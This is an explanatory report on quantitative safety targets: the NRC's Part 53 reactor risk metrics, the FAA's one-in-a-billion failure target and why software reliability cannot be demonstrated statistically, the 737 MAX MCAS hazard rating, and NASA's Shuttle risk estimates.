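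In a 2019 law, Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any reactor technology, which led to Part 53. The older rules, in Parts 50 and 52 of the NRC's regulations, assume that ordinary water cools the reactor. Some newer designs use gas or molten salt instead, and some use fuel that is liquid during normal operation. Companies can still apply under the older parts, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explained in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

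### Why the staff wanted a binding number

Parts 50 and 52 contain detailed requirements for emergency cooling, electric power and other systems. The NRC presumes that a plant that meets all of them gives the public "adequate protection", the legal minimum. Part 53 would drop many of these requirements and let designers choose how to make a plant safe.

In *Alternative Approaches Considered for Selected Topics*, a paper that accompanied the draft rule, NRC staff argued that without a fixed limit on a plant's total risk, nothing in the new rule would match the combined effect of the old requirements. The health objectives would fill that gap as one of several safety criteria. According to the Breakthrough Institute (2022), a research centre that promotes advanced reactors, the staff had told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in September 2021 that the objectives were necessary for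 reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

The staff also expected the objectives to make regulation more predictable, a hope expressed in the 1986 policy statement. A designer who knows them in advance can compare early designs with them.

They considered three alternatives. The first was to use core damage frequency, the usual surrogate, but it has no clear meaning for a reactor whose fuel is already molten. The second was to set new safety goals, but agreeing on them would take years. The third was to leave any measure of total risk out of the rule. Staff would then have to write other criteria, and earlier attempts had mostly derived such criteria from the health objectives anyway.

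The proposal conflicted with the commissioners' 1990 guidance, which said the NRC should not use the safety goals to make specific licensing decisions. Staff replied that PRA had improved since then and that the NRC had come to rely on the objectives more, for example in its decision on spent fuel. But in the spent fuel decision, staff used the objectives to reject an additional requirement, and all existing requirements stayed in force. An underestimate of the risk could do more harm under Part 53, because fewer detailed requirements would be left to protect the public.

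At the NRC's *Public Meeting to Discuss the Part 53 Risk-informed, Technology Inclusive Regulatory Framework* (2022), an industry representative asked whether the new rule would be more burdensome than the old ones for a similar level of safety. Robert Taylor, a senior NRC official, answered that the staff were trying to keep the required level of safety the same.

### The Breakthrough Institute's objections

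Adam Stein set out the Breakthrough Institute's case in a January 2022 white paper. The institute wants advanced reactors built quickly, though it says it takes no money from industry. Stein cited the NRC's own definition of performance-based regulation, which calls for "measurable or calculable parameters" to monitor a plant owner's performance, and argued that the health objectives are neither measurable nor calculable.

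In 2018, cancer killed 155.6 of every 100,000 Americans, so the cancer objective, which allows a plant to add 0.1%, permits about 0.16 more deaths per 100,000. Stein put the usual 95% confidence interval for such death rates at about 4 per 100,000, 25 times the permitted increase. Rates also differ between neighbouring areas and change as screening and treatment improve. Cancers caused by radiation may appear decades after the exposure, too late for a regulator to correct whatever went wrong at the plant.

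The NRC had already considered looking for such cancers. It paid the National Academy of Sciences about $1.5 million to plan a study of people living near nuclear facilities. A pilot at seven sites would have taken three years and cost another $8 million. The NRC agreed that the design was scientifically sound but cancelled the study because the pilot was unlikely to answer basic questions about risk. The academy had warned that a dose of 1 millisievert would raise the risk of leukaemia, one of the cancers most sensitive to radiation, by only about 1.4%, an increase virtually impossible to detect.

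Even a severe accident may cause no detectable change in cancer statistics. After the Fukushima accident, about two million people in the surrounding prefecture received an average of 2 millisieverts. A United Nations scientific committee concluded that any future health effects of the radiation were unlikely to be discernible.

Stein's argument that nobody can directly calculate the risk is weaker. Analysts estimate cancer deaths from radiation doses, mostly by extrapolating from survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. The NRC normally uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small. When the NRC compared it with two models that ignore small doses, each gave a different risk. Stein therefore regarded the results as projections that could not show how well an owner had performed.

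But he acknowledged that analysts can calculate an upper bound on the added risk and compare it with the objectives, and that the NRC already accepts this method. He cited studies that put the risk from existing plants orders of magnitude below the objectives. If the most pessimistic model gives a result 100 times lower than the objective, the regulator doesn't need to know which model is right. The NRC staff wanted applicants to calculate their risk this way rather than count cancers around their plants.

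### How large a cancer study would have to be

Suppose that researchers know the normal rate of cancer deaths exactly, and that it is 1.6 per 1,000 people a year. They follow people near a plant for N person-years, where one person-year is one person followed for one year. Without the plant, they would expect

B = 0.0016 × N

deaths. The actual number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about √B. A plant that only just meets the objective adds 0.001 × B deaths.

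Researchers usually want a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real effect 80% of the time. For a two-sided test, the added deaths must then equal about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 to limit false alarms plus 0.84 to detect the effect):

0.001 × B = 2.8 × √B

This gives √B = 2,800, so B is about 7.8 million deaths. Dividing by 0.0016 gives N ≈ 4.9 billion person-years. An effect ten times as large needs only a hundredth of the data.

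| Rise in cancer deaths | Person-years needed | Time with 50,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 billion | 100,000 years |
| 1% | 50 million | 1,000 years |
| 10% | 500,000 | 10 years |

A study could therefore show that a plant was badly missing the objective, but not that it was meeting it. Researchers would also have to estimate the normal rate from people living elsewhere, which would take about 10 billion person-years in each group if the groups were the same size. More data would not help if the groups differed in some other way. If people near the plant smoked slightly more, enough to raise cancer deaths by 0.1%, the researchers would find an increase that radiation had not caused.

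The calculation also assumes that a plant adds a little risk every year, as a slow leak would, but most of the risk that a PRA estimates comes from rare accidents. Suppose that a severe accident happens once in 10,000 years and gives each nearby resident a 2% chance of fatal cancer. The average risk is 2 in a million a year, which only just meets the objective. Until an accident happened, even a perfect cancer study would find no added deaths at this plant or at one where such accidents were ten times as likely.

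The accident would cause about 1,000 extra deaths among 50,000 residents, which would be easy to see against the about 3,200 cancer deaths normally expected over 40 years. Researchers would learn how harmful the accident was, but not how often to expect one. Stein was right that nobody could enforce the objective by counting cancers. For accidents, though, the main obstacle is that they are rare, which would still be true if doctors could identify every cancer that radiation caused.

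### Radiation dose as a measurable substitute

When the commissioners asked what could replace the objectives, Stein proposed radiation dose. Instruments can measure dose directly, but analysts have to infer cancer deaths from it.

This works well for normal operation. The NRC already limits the dose a member of the public may receive from a plant to 0.1 rem (1 millisievert) a year. Monitoring around the plant can show whether the owner keeps to the limit, and the NRC can act on a breach without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

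For an accident that has not happened, there is no dose to measure. Suppose that analysts expect an accident once in 100,000 years, that it would give each nearby resident 10 rem, and that this dose would raise a person's chance of fatal cancer by half a percentage point. The yearly risk is

1/100,000 × 0.005 = 5 in 100 million

A dose target would remove the half a percentage point from the calculation and end the dispute about the effects of small doses there. The regulator would still have to trust the models behind the 10 rem and the 1 in 100,000. Stein recognised that likelihood matters and suggested a "dose-risk profile", which he left for later work. If such a profile permitted larger doses only in rarer accidents, applicants would again have to show how rare those accidents were.

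People also disagree about which dose to choose. In Part 53, the NRC uses 25 rem as a reference value for design-basis accidents, which designers analyse under cautious assumptions. The NRC's response to public comments (2026) describes an objection that 25 rem is too high, because international bodies recommend between 2 and 10 rem for the public in an emergency. The NRC answered that the figure is a design tool, not an acceptable dose. Hybrid Power Technologies, an energy company, objected that a dose means little without a frequency and suggested pairing 25 rem with 1 in 10,000.

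### What the commissioners decided

In a memorandum of March 2024, the commissioners refused to write the health objectives into the rule. One commissioner's edits deleted the paragraph for "inappropriately codifying specific cumulative risk numbers" and cited the 1990 guidance. The commissioners told staff to require each applicant to propose a measure of the plant's total risk and explain how to calculate it. The measure had to cover every hazard and operating state as far as practicable, and applicants could use simplified methods if they justified them.

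The commissioners also wanted the rule to make clear that the measure was not "a real-time requirement that must be continuously demonstrated by the licensee". The NRC would use it when deciding whether to grant the original licence and when deciding later questions, such as whether to approve a change to the plant. An owner would not have to prove compliance every year, which dealt with one of Stein's main concerns.

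In the same memorandum, the commissioners removed a proposed programme under which owners would have regularly reassessed their plant's hazards and looked for worthwhile improvements. They asked staff to explain how the NRC would track changes in risk without it. The risk figure will therefore matter most before the plant has operated, when the least evidence exists to check it.

The NRC published the final rule, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), on 30 March 2026. Section 53.220 sets no numerical limit but requires an applicant's analysis to include "comprehensive risk metrics" that satisfy "risk performance objectives". A metric is the quantity the applicant calculates, such as a resident's yearly risk of fatal cancer, and the performance objective is the value it has to meet. Both must be acceptable to the NRC and provide "an appropriate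 level of safety".

The NRC calls the 1986 health objectives "one acceptable approach" and says applicants may propose others. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, listed several alternatives. For instance, builders of water-cooled reactors could keep using core damage frequency as their measure, while builders of very small reactors might show that even a worst-case accident would give people nearby only a limited radiation dose.

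The NRC gave flexibility as its main reason, because no single measure suits every technology. It also repeated that no one requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough. The analysis may not rely solely on one design feature, human action or programme to deal with the accidents it covers, however robust. This rule gives the public some protection if the risk estimate is wrong.

Part 53 is stricter than the 1986 policy in one respect. An applicant must meet a risk target to get a licence, although it can propose the target itself. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2024), a group that supports advanced reactors, had described this requirement in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* as a departure from the NRC's earlier use of such measures.

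### Objections to the new approach

The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* welcomed the 2024 decision and described a consensus among stakeholders that the objectives should be dropped. The public comments were more divided. One person wanted the objectives in the rule because they put health ahead of efficiency. Tom Gurdziel, who sent the NRC more than two dozen submissions, asked for an "actual number set" of acceptable risk. Hybrid Power Technologies complained that the new requirement was a "back-door" way of bringing the objectives back.

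Several critics thought the NRC had given up the predictability its staff had wanted. One argued that the NRC could hold similar applicants to different standards, because the rule does not say how safe is safe enough. The same critic added that the NRC took many years to develop its existing risk measures, and that a company could hardly develop one and get it approved within a single licence application. Applicants would therefore fall back on the 1986 objectives. Another commenter feared that such a subjective requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones.

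The NRC acknowledged the concern that flexibility may reduce certainty, but denied that the objectives would become a requirement in practice. The critics' prediction that they would seems more likely, at least for the first applicants. A company that proposes 2 in a million a year for cancer deaths already knows that the NRC will accept the figure, while a company that proposes a new measure has to defend both the measure and the result.

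The Nuclear Energy Institute and the US Nuclear Industry Council wanted the NRC to move the requirement into guidance, which is not binding. The NRC refused, calling the requirement a foundational element of the rule. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) supported keeping it, but wanted applicants to be able to use qualitative methods too. The NRC partly agreed and now allows systematic evaluations of risk other than PRA.

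The two trade groups also argued that an accurate estimate matters less than keeping the risk well below the target. The NRC accepted this and said that a wide margin can justify a less rigorous analysis. But a large error is harder to rule out for a new type of reactor, because it has no operating record to reveal accidents that the designers overlooked. Romney Duffey, another commenter, objected that very low frequencies cannot be verified because they lie outside human experience.

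Duffey also warned that a numerical threshold could backfire. The proposed rule would have required an owner to get NRC approval for a change that reduced a safety margin by 25%. Designers might respond, Duffey said, by claiming or building in less margin so that later changes would not trigger a review. The NRC removed the figure from the rule, saying that a specific threshold could cause problems in practice and that guidance could deal with the matter better.

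### Later proposals in 2026

In August 2026 the NRC asked for comments on its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), which covers acceptable measures and target values. The guidance could restore some predictability by listing options that the staff will accept. It would not be binding, so applicants could still propose something else.

A separate NRC proposal from 2026 could indirectly affect the cancer objective. The NRC wants to remove references to the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. It argues that the principle rests on the linear no-threshold model, which may lead to excessive caution at low doses. The NRC normally uses the same model to convert doses into cancer deaths. If analysts stopped counting deaths from very small doses, a plant's estimated cancer risk would fall even if the plant had not changed.

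## Aviation's one-in-a-billion target and its treatment of software

US rules for airliners require any system failure that would normally destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can support such a figure for hardware with data on how often components fail. They can't do the same for software, so the FAA accepts evidence of careful development instead of an estimate of how often the code will fail.

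### Where the figure came from

The FAA gives the history in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule. In the 1960s, the British regulators who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. They roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of these, so Concorde's systems were to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard proved onerous. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as a complete loss of flight control, and gave each an equal share:

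1 in a million × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per flight-hour

The computer scientist John Rushby gives another justification for the target in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). If 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, they fly about 10 million hours in total. If each of 100 failure conditions has a probability of one in a billion per hour, the expected number of catastrophes in that time is one. But manufacturers now build some types in the thousands. For 5,000 aircraft, the same calculation gives about 50 expected catastrophes, although the FAA defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen in the entire life of all aircraft of one type.

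The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable. That record is evidence for the figure and the FAA's design rules together, but does not show how much the figure contributed. The FAA says the figure is not a goal for the accident rate.

Less severe failures may happen more often.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight-hour |
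|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The binding rule uses only words such as "extremely improbable", while the numbers are non-binding guidance. The FAA may accept an estimate of 3 in a billion for a catastrophic failure because failure data are rarely precise. It may also reject a design that meets the number if experience suggests the failure can happen.

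### How engineers show that hardware complies

No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers therefore install backups and use fault trees to calculate how often several parts will fail together.

Suppose that a control surface has a main motor and a backup, each of which fails once in 100,000 flight-hours. If both work at the start of a one-hour flight, the chance that both fail during it is

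1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion

This is ten times better than the target. But the backup may fail without anyone noticing. If mechanics check it every 1,000 flight-hours, the average chance that it is already broken is about 0.5%, and the risk of losing both rises to 50 in a billion per hour. Meeting the target of one in a billion would require a check every 20 hours. Manufacturers use calculations like this to set maintenance intervals, so for hardware the target affects how often airlines check their equipment.

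As with a reactor's safeguards, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers must look for anything that could disable both motors, such as a burst tyre, leaking fluid or the same maintenance mistake. Where they cannot validate an important assumption, the FAA wants extra caution in the analysis or the design. It also exempts some equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lighting, from the numerical analysis. It could not work out the probability of the many situations that lead to an evacuation, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests for this equipment instead.

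### How long software testing would take

Software fails when an input exposes a mistake that was in the program from the start, not because it wears out. A second copy of the program has the same mistake, so engineers cannot multiply the failure rates of identical copies as they do for motors.

Another option is to test the whole program and count its failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long this would take. They assumed a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights, or one per 10 billion hours, which is ten times as strict as the FAA's hourly figure.

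| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The times would be a tenth as long for the FAA's figure. A single failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate, so a convincing test would take longer.

Developers normally fix each bug they find, and statisticians have tried to predict a program's reliability from how quickly it improves. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 by the time testers found its sixth bug. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

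Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. A flight-control computer processes at least ten inputs a second, so it has billions of chances to fail over its life. If a system received one input a month and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, they would need about 16 days to reach the expected first failure. At one input an hour, they would need 32 years. Computers are now much faster, but Littlewood and Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, warned in a 2011 article that the simulator may differ from real flight and that the program that checks the answers may be wrong.

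### Why separately written programs do not solve the problem

If copies share their mistakes, an obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task. Three programs could run side by side, with the majority answer controlling the aircraft. Suppose that each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about

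3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion

At one input per second, this gives about one failure in 100 million hours, assuming the programs fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the rate could be as high as about one failure in 100 hours.

In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran a million test cases on them. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of those. Each program fails on 1 input in 1,000, so if the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 in a million. The actual rate is 1% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 10,000.

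Testers also cannot confirm that programs as reliable as aviation needs fail independently, although experiments can disprove independence for unreliable programs. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million. Testers who ran them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

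Using several programs may still be worthwhile, since experiments found that it improves reliability. The improvement is just much smaller than the multiplication suggests.

### How much prior belief can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much testing should change a reasonable person's mind, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Suppose that an assessor starts with almost no idea how reliable a program is, and the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

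t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million.

An assessor who already trusts the developers can be more optimistic, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this optimism has to come almost entirely from that trust. In their examples, an assessor who saw a program run for 1,000 hours without failure could give it an even chance of running for a million more only if they had initially put that chance at 46% to 50%. The test raised their confidence by at most four percentage points.

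A developer's record is also weak support. If a method has produced n successes in n projects, and assessors knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that the next project succeeds is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Eight successes out of eight give 90%. Even this is generous, because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that all eight programs were extremely reliable.

Mathematical proof can rule out some mistakes, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining tests, proofs and past experience would justify somewhat stronger claims, though still far short of one in a billion. They did not consider the target unreasonable. A failure with that probability would have about a 10% chance of occurring at least once among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

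In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues more optimistically that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the view in the 1993 papers that testing can support moderate claims. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, the lowest failure probability operators could claim for safety-critical software was 1 in 10,000 each time it had to act. Operators who needed a lower overall risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

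### What the DO-178 standards require instead

Aviation handles software through DO-178, a series of guidelines that committees of industry and government experts first issued in 1982. Engineers first assess what would happen if a function failed, then assign its software a level. The levels run from A, for software that could cause a catastrophe, through B, for software that could cause a hazardous failure, down to E, for failures with no effect on safety.

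The level determines how much evidence developers must produce. The current version, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for Level A, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). The objectives include reviewing the requirements, tracing each one to the code and testing the code. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. People outside the development team must carry out some of the checks.

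None of these objectives is a failure rate. An early version explained that existing methods of estimating software errors could not be trusted enough for certification, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes similar wording from a later one. In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby summed up the approach as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried".

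Aviation has a numerical failure threshold but no way to verify that software meets it, which outsiders can easily miss. For example, *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, describes DO-178 as setting an acceptable failure probability and cites it as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for highly complex systems.

The numerical target therefore affects software less than it appears to. Engineers rank functions by the severity of their failures, and this ranking determines how much effort developers spend on each. Engineers could do this using only the four words in the severity table, without probabilities. The target matters more in the design of the surrounding hardware, where engineers use it to help decide how many backups to install.

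Littlewood and Strigini objected to exempting software in this way. If a one-in-a-billion requirement comes from an analysis of the whole aircraft, it must cover every cause of the failure, including design mistakes. Otherwise an engineer may calculate that broken components cause a failure once in two billion hours, and the risk would appear to meet the target only because the calculation omits software failures, whose rate nobody can estimate. Littlewood and Strigini would prefer to design aircraft so that safety does not depend on extremely reliable software, for example by adding a simple, separate safety monitor. They also noted an argument that requirements too strict to use in certification are more useful in future litigation than in protecting passengers.

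Regulators knew about this gap when they approved the Airbus A320, the airliner that brought computerised flight controls into wide use. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, as saying the authority could not fully verify the quality of the A320's software.

### Whether more rigorous development makes software safer

By 2011, airliners had been flying with critical software for more than 20 years, and investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. Rushby considers this good evidence that the system as a whole works. Software had also prevented many accidents. Half of all aviation deaths used to happen when pilots lost their bearings and flew a sound aircraft into the ground, and computerised warnings largely ended these accidents.

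But DO-178 may not be the only reason for aviation software's good safety record. A few experienced companies make most aircraft systems, designs change slowly, and investigators study every accident closely. Rushby worried that manufacturers were outsourcing software to firms without the same safety culture, which would remove some of this protection without changing the paperwork.

Even in theory, the link between rigour and reliability is not obvious. Checking code more thoroughly provides more evidence that it is correct, whereas the target concerns how often it fails. Rushby connects the two through the probability that software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. Since perfect software never fails, the probability of failure is at most

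P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and test it to show that it fails less than about 1 time in 1,000. Aviation regulators, in effect, assume that imperfect software will fail, so to meet the one-in-a-billion target they would need to believe that only one program in a billion is imperfect.

Rushby doubts that DO-178 provides anything like this. Faulty software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several other incidents, after far fewer than a billion hours of operation. Rushby roughly estimated the failure rate of recent software at 1 in 10 million per hour or worse, which is at least 100 times the target. If testing of the whole aircraft keeps the second factor below 1 in 1,000, a failure rate of 1 in 10 million implies that about 1 program in 10,000 is imperfect, which would be an impressive result for the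 developers.

The reports on these incidents and anecdotal evidence also suggested that essentially all of the failures came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Much of DO-178 is about checking that code matches its requirements, so it may be least effective against the faults that still cause failures.

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success. Nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. They also described a continuing dispute over using probabilities for software. Some practitioners wanted to abandon them because they thought demanding them encourages self-delusion. Others used arguments like those in the 1993 paper to defend DO-178, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate that software meets the one-in-a-billion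 target, certifiers are right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini replied that deciding which practices work better still requires some estimate of how often the resulting systems fail.

### What failure-free operation can support

Later statistical work suggests a more modest way to use operating experience. Instead of trying to justify a claim about an aircraft type's whole life, Rushby and colleagues propose predicting only the next few months. If p is the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, and faulty software fails on each flight with probability q, the chance of completing n flights without a failure is

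p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

If assessors are 90% confident that software is fault-free, they can be at least 90% confident that it will never fail. Failure-free operation then strengthens this prediction. In the worst case, the software is faulty and its failure rate is low enough for it to have survived so far but high enough for it to fail soon.

| Future flights | Chance of no failure, starting with almost no knowledge | Worst-case chance, starting 90% confident of no faults |
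|---|---|---|
| As many as have already gone without failure | 50% | 97% |
| Ten times as many | 9% | 93% |

Regulators could approve a small fleet for six months on the basis of development evidence and flight tests, then use the experience from those six months to support approving a larger fleet for the next period, though this makes passengers part of the test. Rushby and colleagues think this approach explains how certification already works. Somebody still has to justify the 90%, and Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to find out what figure DO-178 supports.

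Other researchers look for conclusions that hold under the least favourable assumptions consistent with the evidence. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the lowest justified probability that software will keep running without failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when test outcomes may depend on one another and the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor may become less confident as the software passes more tests, because the passes are also consistent with a system that is not quite good enough.

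Poor records weaken the evidence further. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) considers cases in which assessors know how many failures occurred but not which kinds. With two failures and two possible kinds, the split could be two and none, one and one, or none and two. A cautious assessor calculates the confidence for each split and uses the lowest. Very long experience is still necessary, but this work shows how much a given record can justify.

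### Guidance on machine learning

Machine learning makes the DO-178 approach harder to apply because developers do not write the rules that a trained network follows, so they can't trace each requirement to particular lines of code. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published draft guidance that added "learning assurance", which covers the choice of training data, the training process and tests of how well the model handles new inputs. The guidance applied to systems that stop learning before they enter service. In its roadmap of the same year, the FAA also distinguished fixed models from those that keep learning, and recommended starting with uses where a failure would do less harm. Both agencies kept the principle that more severe consequences require more rigorous evidence.

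### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered a software function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres.

In its hazard assessment, Boeing rated a mistaken activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure, which may happen up to once in 100,000 flight-hours. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could have 30 such events annually, which is acceptable only if pilots almost always recover. The rating also allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled this design out, whatever the sensor's failure rate.

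The rating depended on an assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator without reproducing the sensor fault or the many accompanying alarms. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but kept the rating. An international panel of regulators concluded that nobody had properly evaluated MCAS as a complete function and that the FAA did not know enough about it.

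MCAS did what its specification called for, which fits Rushby's finding that dangerous software faults come from requirements. Under DO-178, developers could have checked every line of the code and still produced the same behaviour. The early-service approach also did not prevent the second crash, which came less than five months after the first. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its life if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying with a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on a fix.

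The accidents are stronger evidence against how Boeing classified the hazard than against the one-in-a-billion figure, which Boeing never had to apply to this failure in normal flight. But the figure is only useful if engineers first identify which failures are catastrophic, and they make that judgement without using a probability. A company also has an incentive to choose a less severe rating, because it requires fewer backups and less analysis.

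Congress responded in 2020 with a law that calls for clearer documentation of failures and of the time pilots need to respond. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to check with pilots and human-factors specialists that crews will recognise a failure and can deal with it in time, and to use simulators or flight tests for complex situations. The FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of pilot error. Manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the crew responds correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive.

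## NASA's crew-loss probabilities, from the Shuttle to commercial capsules

In the 1980s, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. They had little analysis to support this figure, and it was far too low. In 2014, NASA signed contracts that required Boeing and SpaceX to keep the risk of losing a crew below 1 in 270 per mission, as estimated by a probabilistic risk assessment. This requirement led both companies to make their capsules safer. But in 2024, thruster failures endangered the first crew of Boeing's Starliner after NASA had recorded that the capsule met the requirement.

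### What engineers and managers believed before Challenger

The Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, asked NASA staff how likely they had thought such a loss was. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that working engineers put the probability at roughly 1 in 100 per launch and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have expected to lose only one Shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

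Estimates for the main engines alone differed even more.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to the managers whose estimate was about 300 times lower than theirs. Feynman made a rough estimate of his own from the engines' running record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds, but only three of those failures came in the second half. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was about

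500 ÷ 250,000 = 1 in 500 per engine per mission

Known problems that engineers had not yet solved would add to this.

A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's boosters, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two boosters, so its risk of a booster failure was double the rate for one.

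NASA officials had rejected this comparison in a 1985 safety analysis because most of those rockets carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they wrote, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials added that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities, but the Shuttle's own engineers had used their judgement to put the chance of failure at about 1 in 100. NASA's reluctance to use numerical probabilities went back to Apollo, when an analysis put the chance of success below 5% and the agency's administrator stopped such work because he feared the numbers could do harm.

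Feynman suggested two explanations for the low figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers.

### What NASA later calculated

Near the end of the programme, NASA's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the latest Shuttle PRA to estimate the actual risk at important points since the first flight. It found that the risk had hardly improved over the first 25 flights. The risk then fell in steps, mostly after accidents had revealed the main dangers, and ended almost ten times lower than it began.

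*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), gives Hamlin's estimates of 1 in 12 for the first flight and then 1 in 10. A newspaper report quoted in Westgard's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (2011) put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. By any of these figures, the managers' estimate was about 10,000 times too low and the engineers' about 10 times too low.

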